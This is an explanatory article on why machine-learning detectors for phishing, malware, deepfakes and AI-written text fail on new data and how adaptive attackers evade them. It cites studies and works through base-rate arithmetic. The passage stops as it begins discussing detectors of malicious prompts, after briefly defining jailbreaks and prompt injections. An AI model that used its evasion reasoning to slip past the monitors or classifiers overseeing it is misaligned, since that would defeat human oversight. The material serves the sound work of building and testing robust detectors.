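# Why detectors trained on narrow data are brittle, and how adversaries evade them

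## What is a detection model, and what does it mean for one to overfit?

A detection model, or detector, is a program that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Email services run detectors against spam and phishing, and antivirus products run them against malware. Newer detectors target deepfakes, text written by language models, and prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. To build most detectors, developers collect past examples labelled as bad or harmless, and a learning algorithm finds patterns that separate the two groups.

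A detector built this way can score almost perfectly in testing and still do badly in use. One cause is narrow training, where the examples come from few sources, a short period or a handful of attack types, while later inputs come from elsewhere. The other is that people whose messages or programs get flagged have a motive to change them until they get through. Researchers have studied this kind of evasion since the mid-2000s, when the first papers showed that slight edits to spam could defeat the simple filters of the day (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026).

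### From labelled examples to an alert

Suppose a company wants a filter for phishing, the emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Its engineers take the phishing messages that the security team confirmed in last year's mail, along with a sample of that year's ordinary messages. These messages are the training data. The training distribution is the population of mail they came from, with its particular senders, staff and months.

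The engineers then turn each message into features, which are numbers that describe it, such as how often each word occurs, whether the link leads to the sender's own domain, and how many people received it. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, used the number of recipients as a feature for detecting phishing sent from hijacked accounts inside an organisation, because 95% of the hijacked accounts in their training data had written to 25 or more people. Neural networks learn many of their features from the raw text, but the later steps are the same.

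The learning algorithm combines the features into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights until last year's phishing tends to score high and last year's ordinary mail tends to score low. The score only has to put messages in a useful order, so it doesn't need to be a probability.

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to choose the threshold. The organisation decides what share of legitimate mail it can tolerate flagging, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of a sample of legitimate mail exceeds. The threshold therefore depends on whose legitimate mail the engineers had available.

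### Error rates, and why rare threats are hard

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

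None of these figures depends on how common bad cases are. Precision does. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and it is what the person reading the alerts actually experiences. If p is the share of bad cases among all inputs, then

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate).

If a malware detector scans 1,000,000 files and 1 in 1,000 is malicious, there are 1,000 malicious files and 999,000 harmless ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 950 of the malicious files but also flags 9,990 harmless ones. Under 9% of its 10,940 alerts are correct.

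Better detection barely helps here. A true positive rate of 100% would bring precision only to about 9%, because the false alerts come from a group 999 times larger than the malicious one. Only a lower false positive rate changes the picture:

| False positive rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 950 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 950 | 90.5% |
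| 0.001% | about 10 | 950 | 99.0% |

The table overstates how well a real detector would do in the lower rows, because it holds the true positive rate at 95% throughout. A real detector has to raise its threshold to reach those rows, so it misses more malicious files.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touched ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a third of its alarms would be false at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 98% would be false at 1 in 1,000. He expected that a security officer in that position would soon learn to ignore every alarm. He admitted that his inputs were guesses, but in later measurements of real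 email, attacks make up at least as small a share of the data. Ho and colleagues worked with 113 million emails from 92 organisations, of which 1,902 were known to be lateral phishing messages. A 1% false positive rate on those emails would mean more than a million false alerts. They called rates of 1–10% untenable, and their own detector caught 87.3% of the known attacks with fewer than four false positives per million emails. The 87.3% doesn't account for attacks that no user reported and no detector found.

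The same arithmetic shows why accuracy and AUC can be misleading. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and in the malware example a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9%. AUC is harder to inflate, but it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to tolerate in practice. If a detector scores every malicious file above 99% of harmless files and below the other 1%, its AUC is 0.99, yet it catches nothing at any false positive rate under 1%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give a milder case, with one attack per hundred harmless events, in which the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is only about one half. They recommend reporting precision, and computing AUC only over false positive rates that are tolerable in practice.

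So a usable detector needs a threshold high enough that only a tiny fraction of harmless cases score above it. Small changes in what harmless cases look like can then greatly change the number of false alerts.

### Two senses of overfitting

The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* defines overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". The crudest form is memorisation. A phishing filter could store the exact text of every phishing message from last year and flag only those. It would make no errors on its training data, but it would miss any phishing message it had not stored.

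Engineers guard against this with a held-out test. They set aside a random part of last year's mail before training, then measure the filter's errors on it afterwards. A filter that has memorised its training mail does far worse on the held-out part than on the part it trained on. The method assumes that the training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, P. The held-out error is then a fair estimate of the filter's error on unlimited further mail from P. Dive into Deep Learning notes that nothing follows about mail from another distribution, Q, without further assumptions about how P and Q are related.

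The filter can also fail without having memorised anything. Suppose most phishing messages at the company last year imitated a parcel service, and the ordinary mail in the sample came from an office that never received parcels. The filter learns to treat delivery vocabulary as a strong sign of phishing. This pattern is real in last year's mail, so it also holds in the held-out part, and the filter passes its test with, say, 99% accuracy. In the new year the phishers switch to fake links to shared documents, and the filter lets their messages through. The company also opens a warehouse that gets delivery notices all day, and the filter blocks them.

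The filter has overfit to a distribution, meaning that it relies on patterns that hold in the training sources but not beyond them. The test correctly measured the filter's low error on P, but no amount of held-out mail from P could have revealed its high error on Q. More training mail from the same office and year would not have fixed that error either.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction in different terms. They use "overfitting" for rules that work on the training examples but fail on held-out ones, and "shortcut" for rules that pass the held-out test but fail on data from elsewhere. In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well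 on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. Both rules fit the original pictures equally well, so testing on more pictures of the same kind could not show which one the network had learned.

Many test results in phishing research warrant this suspicion. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports that three standard learning methods reached 99.9–100% accuracy on 3,000 test samples, and adds that "results this clean should raise eyebrows", since the models may have picked up artefacts of the dataset. A near-perfect score does not prove that they did, because some problems are easy. Deciding the question requires testing on mail from a different source. Hakim and colleagues report such a test for filters that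 had near-perfect held-out scores on older public mail. With thresholds set on that mail to flag 1% of legitimate messages, the filters flagged 20.2–22.9% of the legitimate messages in a 2025 collection. They still ranked phishing above legitimate mail quite well, but the thresholds were wrong for the new mail, a problem that AUC would not have revealed because it ignores the threshold.

Held-out tests can also miss overfitting. The 2025 collection contains emails along with versions that language models rewrote. Hakim and colleagues found that after a random split, 96% of the test emails had a closely related email in the training set, so a filter that had memorised its training emails would score well on the test.

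### Distribution shift and evasion

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. It can happen without anyone intending it. When it builds up over time, as threats and ordinary behaviour change, it is called concept drift.

*Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes drift as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y), where x is a message's features and y is its label. This distribution factors into P(x), how common each kind of message is, and P(y|x), the chance that a message of a given kind is phishing. Either can change without the other. The company's new warehouse changes P(x), because delivery notices become common. If phishers start to copy the company's own document-sharing notices word for word, P(y|x) changes, because a message that was nearly always harmless last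 year is now often an attack, and a filter with last year's weights is wrong about it.

The proportion of attacks can also change, even if the attacks look the same as before. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, but precision changes. In the malware example, if malicious files fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the same detector's precision would drop from just under 9% to just under 1%.

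In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that the detector misses it while the input still does its job. A phishing message must still persuade its reader, and a malicious program must still run. The attacker can try any change that meets this requirement. Let A(x) be the set of all rewrites of a message x that would still fool the recipient, and let s be the detector's score and t its threshold. The attacker needs just one rewrite x′ in A(x) with s(x′) ≤ t. A true positive rate of 99% on ordinary phishing is weak evidence that no such rewrite exists, because it is an average over messages that nobody selected for their low scores. Tekeste and colleagues therefore treat robustness to natural shift and robustness to attack as separate problems, with the latter concerned with the worst case.

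In practice, drift and evasion overlap. In *Profiler*, Wu (2022) uses the term concept drift for both the weakness of phishing detectors on varied attacks, which Wu attributes to limited training data, and the small changes attackers make to evade them. Grouping them makes some sense, because an edit that gets one phisher through a popular filter will spread to others and become part of ordinary phishing by next year. Some of what researchers measure as drift is therefore probably old evasion. The distinction still matters when judging a detector, because retraining on fresh data can correct for a change in ordinary phishing, but an attacker can study the retrained detector and look for a new way to evade it.

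### Static tests and adaptive attackers

A static test set is a collection of known attacks that stays the same whichever detector is being tested, such as the held-out part of last year's mail. Ho and colleagues used a much better one. They trained their detector on mail from 52 organisations between April and June 2018, then tested it on later months from the same organisations and on mail from 40 others, which they had set aside at random before looking at any data. This test had a fair chance of revealing whether the detector had only learned the habits of the first 52 organisations.

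This test could not measure how an attacker who knew about the detector would respond, and Ho and colleagues did not claim that the detector was robust against "motivated adversaries". The number of recipients is a good clue as long as phishers write to many people at once, but phishers can reduce that number if they accept reaching fewer victims.

An adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack in response to the particular detector. Testing against such an attacker requires someone to study the detector, change the attacks, see what gets through and try again. Attack messages that defeated an earlier filter are no substitute, because once collected they are a static set. A new filter may catch all of them and still miss the first message written to evade it.

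Arp and colleagues hold that a security evaluation should usually assume an adaptive adversary. Where possible, that adversary should have white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, rather than black-box access, where the attacker sees only its outputs. The researchers reviewed 30 papers from the previous decade's leading security conferences and found that more than half made assumptions about the attacker that were at least partly inadequate. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still passes on their list of pitfalls to people designing experiments.

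Adaptive tests also have a weakness, because their usual result, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed), depends on the tester's skill and patience as well as on the detector. A high rate shows that the detector can be beaten under the stated conditions, but a low rate may only mean that the tester gave up early. For this reason, Tekeste and colleagues want black-box studies to disclose how many queries and how much computing the attacker had.

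## Why does narrow training data produce a brittle detector?

The filter that treated delivery vocabulary as a sign of phishing had learned a rule that fitted all of last year's mail. Other rules fitted that mail just as well, and some would have kept working in the new year. When training data are narrow, many rules fit them equally well, and the usual training procedure has no way to select the ones that will keep working.

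### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose a malware detector uses only two features of a file. S, the real signal, is 1 if the file does something malicious, such as encrypting the user's documents, and 0 otherwise. A, an artefact, is 1 if the file shows traces of a particular packer (a tool that compresses programs), and 0 otherwise. All the malware in the training data came from one gang that used this packer, so every malicious training file has S = 1 and A = 1. Every harmless training file has S = 0 and A = 0.

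Now compare a signal rule, which flags a file if S > 0.5, with a mixed rule, which flags it if 2A + S > 1.5:

| File | A | S | 2A + S | Mixed rule | Signal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in training | 1 | 1 | 3 | flags | flags |
| Harmless file in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| New malware without the packer | 0 | 1 | 1 | passes (missed attack) | flags |
| New harmless file with the packer | 1 | 0 | 2 | flags (false alarm) | passes |

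Both rules classify the training files perfectly, as well as any held-out files from the same sources. A rule of the form aA + bS > t separates the training files whenever 0 ≤ t < a + b. It classifies the new files correctly only if a ≤ t < b, meaning that the signal alone raises an alert and the artefact alone does not.

Nothing in the training data steers the learning algorithm toward those values. A and S are equal in every training file, so an algorithm that starts with equal weights and treats both features alike will end with a = b. If it then puts the threshold halfway between the two groups, t equals a, and malware without the packer scores exactly t. Whether the detector catches such malware then depends on incidental details of training, such as the random starting weights that most training programs use.

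In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is an epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. Pairs of values that fit the early counts equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

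To look for the same problem in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies performed almost identically on held-out images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

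A larger network with far more training data did better on average but had the same problem. Its copies averaged 86.2% on held-out images, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on low-contrast images the standard deviation was 1.9 points. The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. These copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

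*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) applies the same reasoning to detectors of AI-written text. If the set of possible rules is rich enough, many will perfectly separate human text from the AI text in the training data. Only some of those will also separate human text from the output of a new language model or a rewriting tool. The argument assumes that at least one rule can do both. If AI text became statistically identical to human text, no detector could work, however varied its training data.

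### Shortcuts

The signal and the artefact were equally good predictors in the two-feature example, but often the artefact is better. Suppose some malware hides its behaviour, so that S = 1 in only 95% of malicious files, while A = 1 in all of them. In a held-out test, a rule that uses only the signal misses 5% of the attacks, and one that uses only the artefact misses none. An engineer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the one that uses the artefact.

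D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, because the best rule for the training distribution is itself a bad one. They cite a skin cancer detector that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' examinations, so they improved the predictions, but they would be missing if the detector were used before a doctor examined the patient.

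Both situations lead to shortcuts like the one in the star-and-moon experiment. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital was enough for a reasonably good guess. They trace such failures to how these networks are trained, which rewards any feature that separates the classes in the dataset, whether or not it is related to what defines the class.

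Proving that a detector uses a shortcut is usually hard, but researchers did it for detectors trained on GenImage, a large benchmark that combines photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with pictures from eight AI generators. The usual test is to train a detector on one generator's pictures and measure its accuracy on all eight. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) noticed that the real and generated pictures also differed in file format and size. The photographs were JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, and they came in many sizes. The generated pictures were PNG files, which discard nothing, and each generator produced a single size.

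To find out whether detectors relied on the format, they first compressed the test pictures. Even light compression made detectors classify most generated pictures as real. But compression might have destroyed traces of the generator, so they also tested a detector trained on Midjourney pictures on uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces. It classified 80.5% of these photographs as real, 94.8% after light compression, and all of them after heavy compression. The detector was treating compression itself as a sign that a picture was real.

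Detectors also made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then built a training set without these differences. They used only photographs with one compression setting and applied the same setting to the generated pictures. They also chose photographs close in size to the generated pictures and balanced the subjects of the two classes. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. Average accuracy across the eight generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a second type of network. The before and after results aren't fully comparable, because Grommelt and colleagues also compressed the PNG test pictures for the new detectors.

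However, detectors trained on the generator Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, a generator with the same picture size. Their earlier success on Wukong had probably come in part from the size shortcut, so the original benchmark had overstated how well they generalised. The problem extended beyond GenImage. In all six datasets that Grommelt and colleagues listed, most of the real pictures had been JPEG-compressed and the generated ones had not.

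### Cases missing from the training data

A detector can also fail on a new case because its training data contain nothing like it. The phishing filter missed fake document links because its phishing training examples included none, and it blocked the warehouse's delivery notices because its harmless examples included none.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, encountered both problems when they trained detectors of AI-written Czech. Their human texts came from newspapers, magazines and books published between 2009 and 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote imitations of these to serve as the AI texts. One detector weighed only which words a text contained, and the other was a neural network that already had a general model of Czech. The table gives the share of texts that each detector got wrong.

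| Test texts | Word-based detector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| AI: GPT-4o, as in training | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| AI: GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| AI: Llama 3.1, from Meta | 26.9% | 7.3% |
| Human: newspapers, magazines and books, as in training | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Human: Wikipedia | 9.4% | 15.2% |
| Human: thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 | 80.2% | 66.2% |

GPT-4o-mini was also missing from the training data, but it is closely related to GPT-4o, and both detectors detected its text easily. A gap in the bad class therefore matters most when the missing attack differs from the known ones in the features the detector uses. The thesis abstracts predate ChatGPT, so almost every alert on them was false. A university that trusted the 99% held-out accuracy and ran either detector on its students' abstracts would have accused most of the students.

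The best-known false alarms of this kind involve people who write in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice essays, from a Chinese forum, for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written and 5.2% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

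Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each word dᵢ the probability P(dᵢ | earlier words), the average of −log P over the text is its entropy, and the exponential of the entropy is its perplexity. AI text and the writing of people with a small English vocabulary both tend to have low perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

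The rise is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had by then written part of the American essays. The fall is stronger evidence, since AI editing made the non-native writers' essays look less like AI writing. The two groups are also hard to compare, because they differed in age and task as well as native language. Liang and colleagues noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model. They also didn't examine what human writing the developers had used. It is plausible that the developers built their detectors around fluent native prose, which would explain the false alarms, but the study doesn't establish this.

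Companies that sell detectors dispute that the problem persists. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on non-native English, against 0.01% overall. These are the company's own figures, but its detector might do better because of how it works and how it is trained. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes it as a trained classifier that does not use perplexity, whereas its competitor GPTZero still does. Pangram also searches repeatedly for examples that are difficult for its detector and adds them to the training data, which is a direct way to fill gaps in the harmless class.

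Independent evidence is more mixed. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, on the same essays that Liang and colleagues used. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is much lower than the 2023 average of 61.2%, but the gap between the two groups is still large. Perplexity didn't explain the gap, because Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to the entropy of the essays.

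The pattern that Liang and colleagues described did not appear in Czech. Essays by non-native speakers had higher entropy than those by native speakers, probably because grammatical errors are frequent in Czech and hard for a language model to predict. Al Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias in any of their three detectors, although their neural network seemed biased at first. It wrongly flagged 47.6% of the non-native essays and only 28.4% of those by native schoolchildren. The schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which were absent from the training data, and the network apparently treated rare characters as a sign of a human author. With ordinary spaces instead, it wrongly flagged 57.6% of the schoolchildren's essays.

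In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided comparing different writers by using 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, each before and after a professional editor had improved the English. They treated every alert on the 104,752 documents dated 2018–2022 as false. Across 13 publicly available detectors, the false positive rate on the unedited versions ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The highest rates are not very informative, because the researchers rescaled every detector's scores and applied the same threshold of 0.5 to all of them.

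The effect of editing is more informative because it differed between detectors. If non-native style triggered the false alarms, better English should reduce them. The false alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for MAGE, a classifier trained on labelled text, but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities. (The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but the same directions.) The study has no native writers for comparison, it omits commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data. Still, it suggests that no single writing style is safe with every detector. Non-native writers are at risk when their style is far from a particular detector's human examples or close to its AI examples, so the risk varies by detector.

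### Too few examples for robustness

The quantity of training data matters as well as its content, particularly if the detector has to withstand deliberate changes to its inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, even when the training data come from the right distribution.

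Their main result concerns a simple model with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each case consists of d measurements, x = yθ + noise. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each measurement is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). An attacker may change every measurement by up to ε.

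In this model, one training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. But when the noise is near the top of the permitted range, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance against the attacker with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor. About ε²√d examples are enough. The number of extra examples needed to resist the attacker therefore grows with d, the number of measurements.

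Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. With one training example, the detector can use yx as its weights and score a new case by the weighted sum of that case's measurements. Each weight is the true value, +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation 5. On an ordinary new case from the positive class, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the measurements, so the noise mostly cancels out in the sum. The score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it rarely falls below zero and the detector is nearly always right.

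An attacker who knows the weights can shift every measurement by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. These shifts all add up, so the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.5, a tenth of the ordinary noise, the score falls by about 20,000 and the detector gets almost every case wrong. If the detector instead averages 100 training examples, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, and the detector still classifies correctly.

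The result doesn't carry over directly to malware or text, where attackers can't change every feature by the same small amount. It also depends on the model. In the paper's second model, every measurement is +1 or −1, and a detector can remove small changes by first rounding each measurement to the nearer value, so it no longer needs the extra data. But Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on standard image collections, and this kind of data shortage is one possible reason why detectors overfit when developers train them on attacks.

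### When more data helps, and when it has to be different data

More examples from the same sources reduce noise, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, and make the training data more likely to include rare cases. If an attack family makes up a share q of a source, the chance that n random examples contain none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a family that makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, that chance is 37% with 10,000 examples and less than 1 in 20,000 with 100,000. If the source contains none of the family, q is zero and more examples from that source won't help.

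Additional sources help in a way that additional examples can't. Suppose engineers want to know how strongly a certain word points to phishing. The true strength differs between organisations with variance τ², and individual messages add noise with variance σ². If the engineers collect m messages from each of k organisations, their estimate of the average strength has variance

τ²/k + σ²/(km).

Collecting more messages per organisation shrinks only the second term. With τ² = 1 and σ² = 9, the variance is 0.200 for 10,000 messages from each of 5 organisations, but 0.022 for 100 messages from each of 50 organisations, which is a tenth as many messages in total. These figures assume that the organisations are a random sample of those that will use the detector. They don't apply to attackers, who can choose to behave unlike anyone in the sample.

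*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) cites earlier work in which deepfake detectors also generalised better as the number and diversity of generators in the training data grew. Miyachi and Uys have a commercial interest in this finding because their company, BitMind, sells a detector that it keeps updating with pictures from new generators.

More varied training data removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the artefact and the label. Adding a ninth generator to GenImage would not have stopped detectors from relying on compression if its pictures had also been PNG files. In the two-feature example, a million more files from the same gang would change nothing. Adding some malware without the packer would rule out the mixed rule, but A + S > 0.5 would still be perfect on the training data, and it flags every harmless program that uses the packer. The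 training data would also need harmless files with the packer to rule out that rule.

Developers can sometimes produce the missing combinations themselves. Ren and colleagues describe the standard method for AI text, in which a language model rewrites human texts from before 2022. Both classes then cover the same topics, so the detector can't use topic as a shortcut. Al Ali and colleagues inserted random characters and spaces into their training and test texts, and the neural network's false positive rate on thesis abstracts fell from 66.2% to 35.0% without any new documents. This approach only helps with features that developers think to vary. Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of their images, but the real pictures still came from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion had been trained on a different collection of photographs. A detector could in principle tell the two collections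 apart by style.

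## How far does accuracy fall on new data when nobody is attacking?

A random held-out test can't measure accuracy on new data, so researchers instead hold back all the data from one period, source or type of attack. In these tests, detectors lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their ability.

### Three ways to hold data back

A time split trains a detector on data from before a certain date and tests it on data from after that date. A random split puts files from the same criminal campaign in both the training and test sets, and some training files are newer than the test files. *TESSERACT*, a 2019 study of Android malware detectors by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, argued that malware researchers had overstated their results by using random splits and by testing on an unrealistically high share of malware.

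In a source split, researchers train a detector on every source but one, measure its accuracy on the one they left out, and repeat this for each source. A detector can't score higher by learning one collector's habits, such as a file format or a favourite topic, unless another source shares them.

A family split holds back a type of bad case from training. For malware, the type is usually a family of related programs, and for deepfakes it is the generator that made them.

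The same detector can score very differently on the three splits. In a time split, the training and test data are collected the same way, so a shortcut that comes from the collection method still works on the test data. A source split removes that shortcut, but the test data may be older than the training data. A family split usually keeps familiar harmless cases, so it measures missed attacks better than false alarms.

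### Malware

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They took 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks, from September 2023 to September 2024, and tested it on the last 12. The detector used LightGBM, a standard method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

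On the 12 later weeks, the detector had a ROC AUC of 0.9969 and caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. (Another passage of the paper gives the AUC as 0.9949.) Joyce and colleagues concluded that their features resist drift over short periods. They gave no score for a random split of the same files, so how much the time gap lowered performance is unknown, but an AUC this high leaves little room for a large drop.

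Joyce and colleagues labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless if none did after a later scan. They threw out the files in between, which are probably the hardest to classify, so the test was easier than real use in this respect.

Joyce and colleagues also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. Every product on VirusTotal missed each file at first, but at least five detected it when they scanned it again a month or more later. The researchers combined these files with the 303,000 harmless files from the ordinary test, and did the same with 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training set.

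| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all test files | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Files that every product first missed | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.8992 |

ROC AUC doesn't depend on how common malware is, so it can be compared across the first two rows. The chance that a random harmless file scores higher than a random malicious one rises roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

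The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate at every threshold. Unlike ROC AUC, this score depends on how common malware is, because precision does. If the detector caught 94.48% of the malware in every row at a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would be 99% in the first row, 66% in the second and 46% in the third. The fall from 0.9971 to 0.5722 therefore reflects both harder and rarer malware, so the score is a poor way to compare the rows. Joyce and colleagues prefer it for the missed files because ROC AUC hides the burden of false alerts, which is a good reason to report it.

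The same problem affects the result for unseen families. Joyce and colleagues wrote that performance "clearly degrades" on them, but some or all of the fall to 0.8992 could come from the smaller share of malware. A fair comparison would use 2,709 random files from known families with the same harmless files. The table does show that unseen families are easier to detect than the files every product missed, because they score higher despite being rarer.

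The missed files also don't measure drift, because they come from all 64 weeks and many are no newer than the training data. Joyce and colleagues selected them because other detectors had failed on them, and files that 70 products missed are likely to be hard for another detector too. Some of the files' makers had probably tried to evade antivirus products, so the set probably isn't free of attackers either. The result does show that a detector with a nearly perfect average can be much weaker on a particular group of files. Averages on malware can hide such groups because 12 of the 6,787 families in the dataset account for 34% of its malicious files.

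Broader training does not always make a detector better. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues trained one detector on all six file types and six others on a single type each. Each specialised detector had a higher ROC AUC on its own type than the general one. On the missed PDF files, the PDF detector scored 0.9066 and the general one 0.7804. Narrow training does no harm if it matches the inputs the detector will receive.

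### Moving a malware detector to another collection

Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained detectors on two public collections of Windows programs, EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, and tested them on four others that describe files with the same set of features. One of the four, ERMDS, consists of programs that were obfuscated, or altered to hide how they work. The researchers then repeated the training with ERMDS included. The table gives the results for LightGBM, their best method on held-out files from the training sources.

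| Test data | ROC AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | ROC AUC with ERMDS in training | Caught at 1% false positives with ERMDS in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training sources | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.998 | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM: threats from 2022 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 0.998 | 96.0% |
| INFERNO: malware made with security-testing tools | 0.977 | 86.5% | 0.984 | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M: a very large general collection | 0.949 | 35.5% | 0.654 | 6.0% |
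| ERMDS | 0.550 | 9.4% | – | – |

The age of the files doesn't explain these results. The detector performed almost as well on TRITIUM, which is newer than anything in the original training data, but caught barely a third of the malware in SOREL-20M, which comes from roughly the same years as that data. The AUC on SOREL-20M was still 0.949, so a researcher who reported only that figure would have missed most of the drop in detection.

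Adding the obfuscated programs made the detector far worse on SOREL-20M. Other learning methods lost less, but the best AUC on that collection still fell from 0.954 to 0.848. The best scores rose slightly on TRITIUM and INFERNO. Vieira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that obfuscated files spread out the features within each class and so narrow the gap between malware and harmless programs. Their results show that more varied training data can make a detector worse on a collection that the new data don't resemble.

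### Malicious prompts

Source splits matter even more for prompts, because researchers usually build the training data by combining many small public datasets. Some contain jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a chatbot past its safety training. Others contain prompt injections, which plant instructions in an email or other document that an AI agent will read. The harmless examples often come from different datasets.

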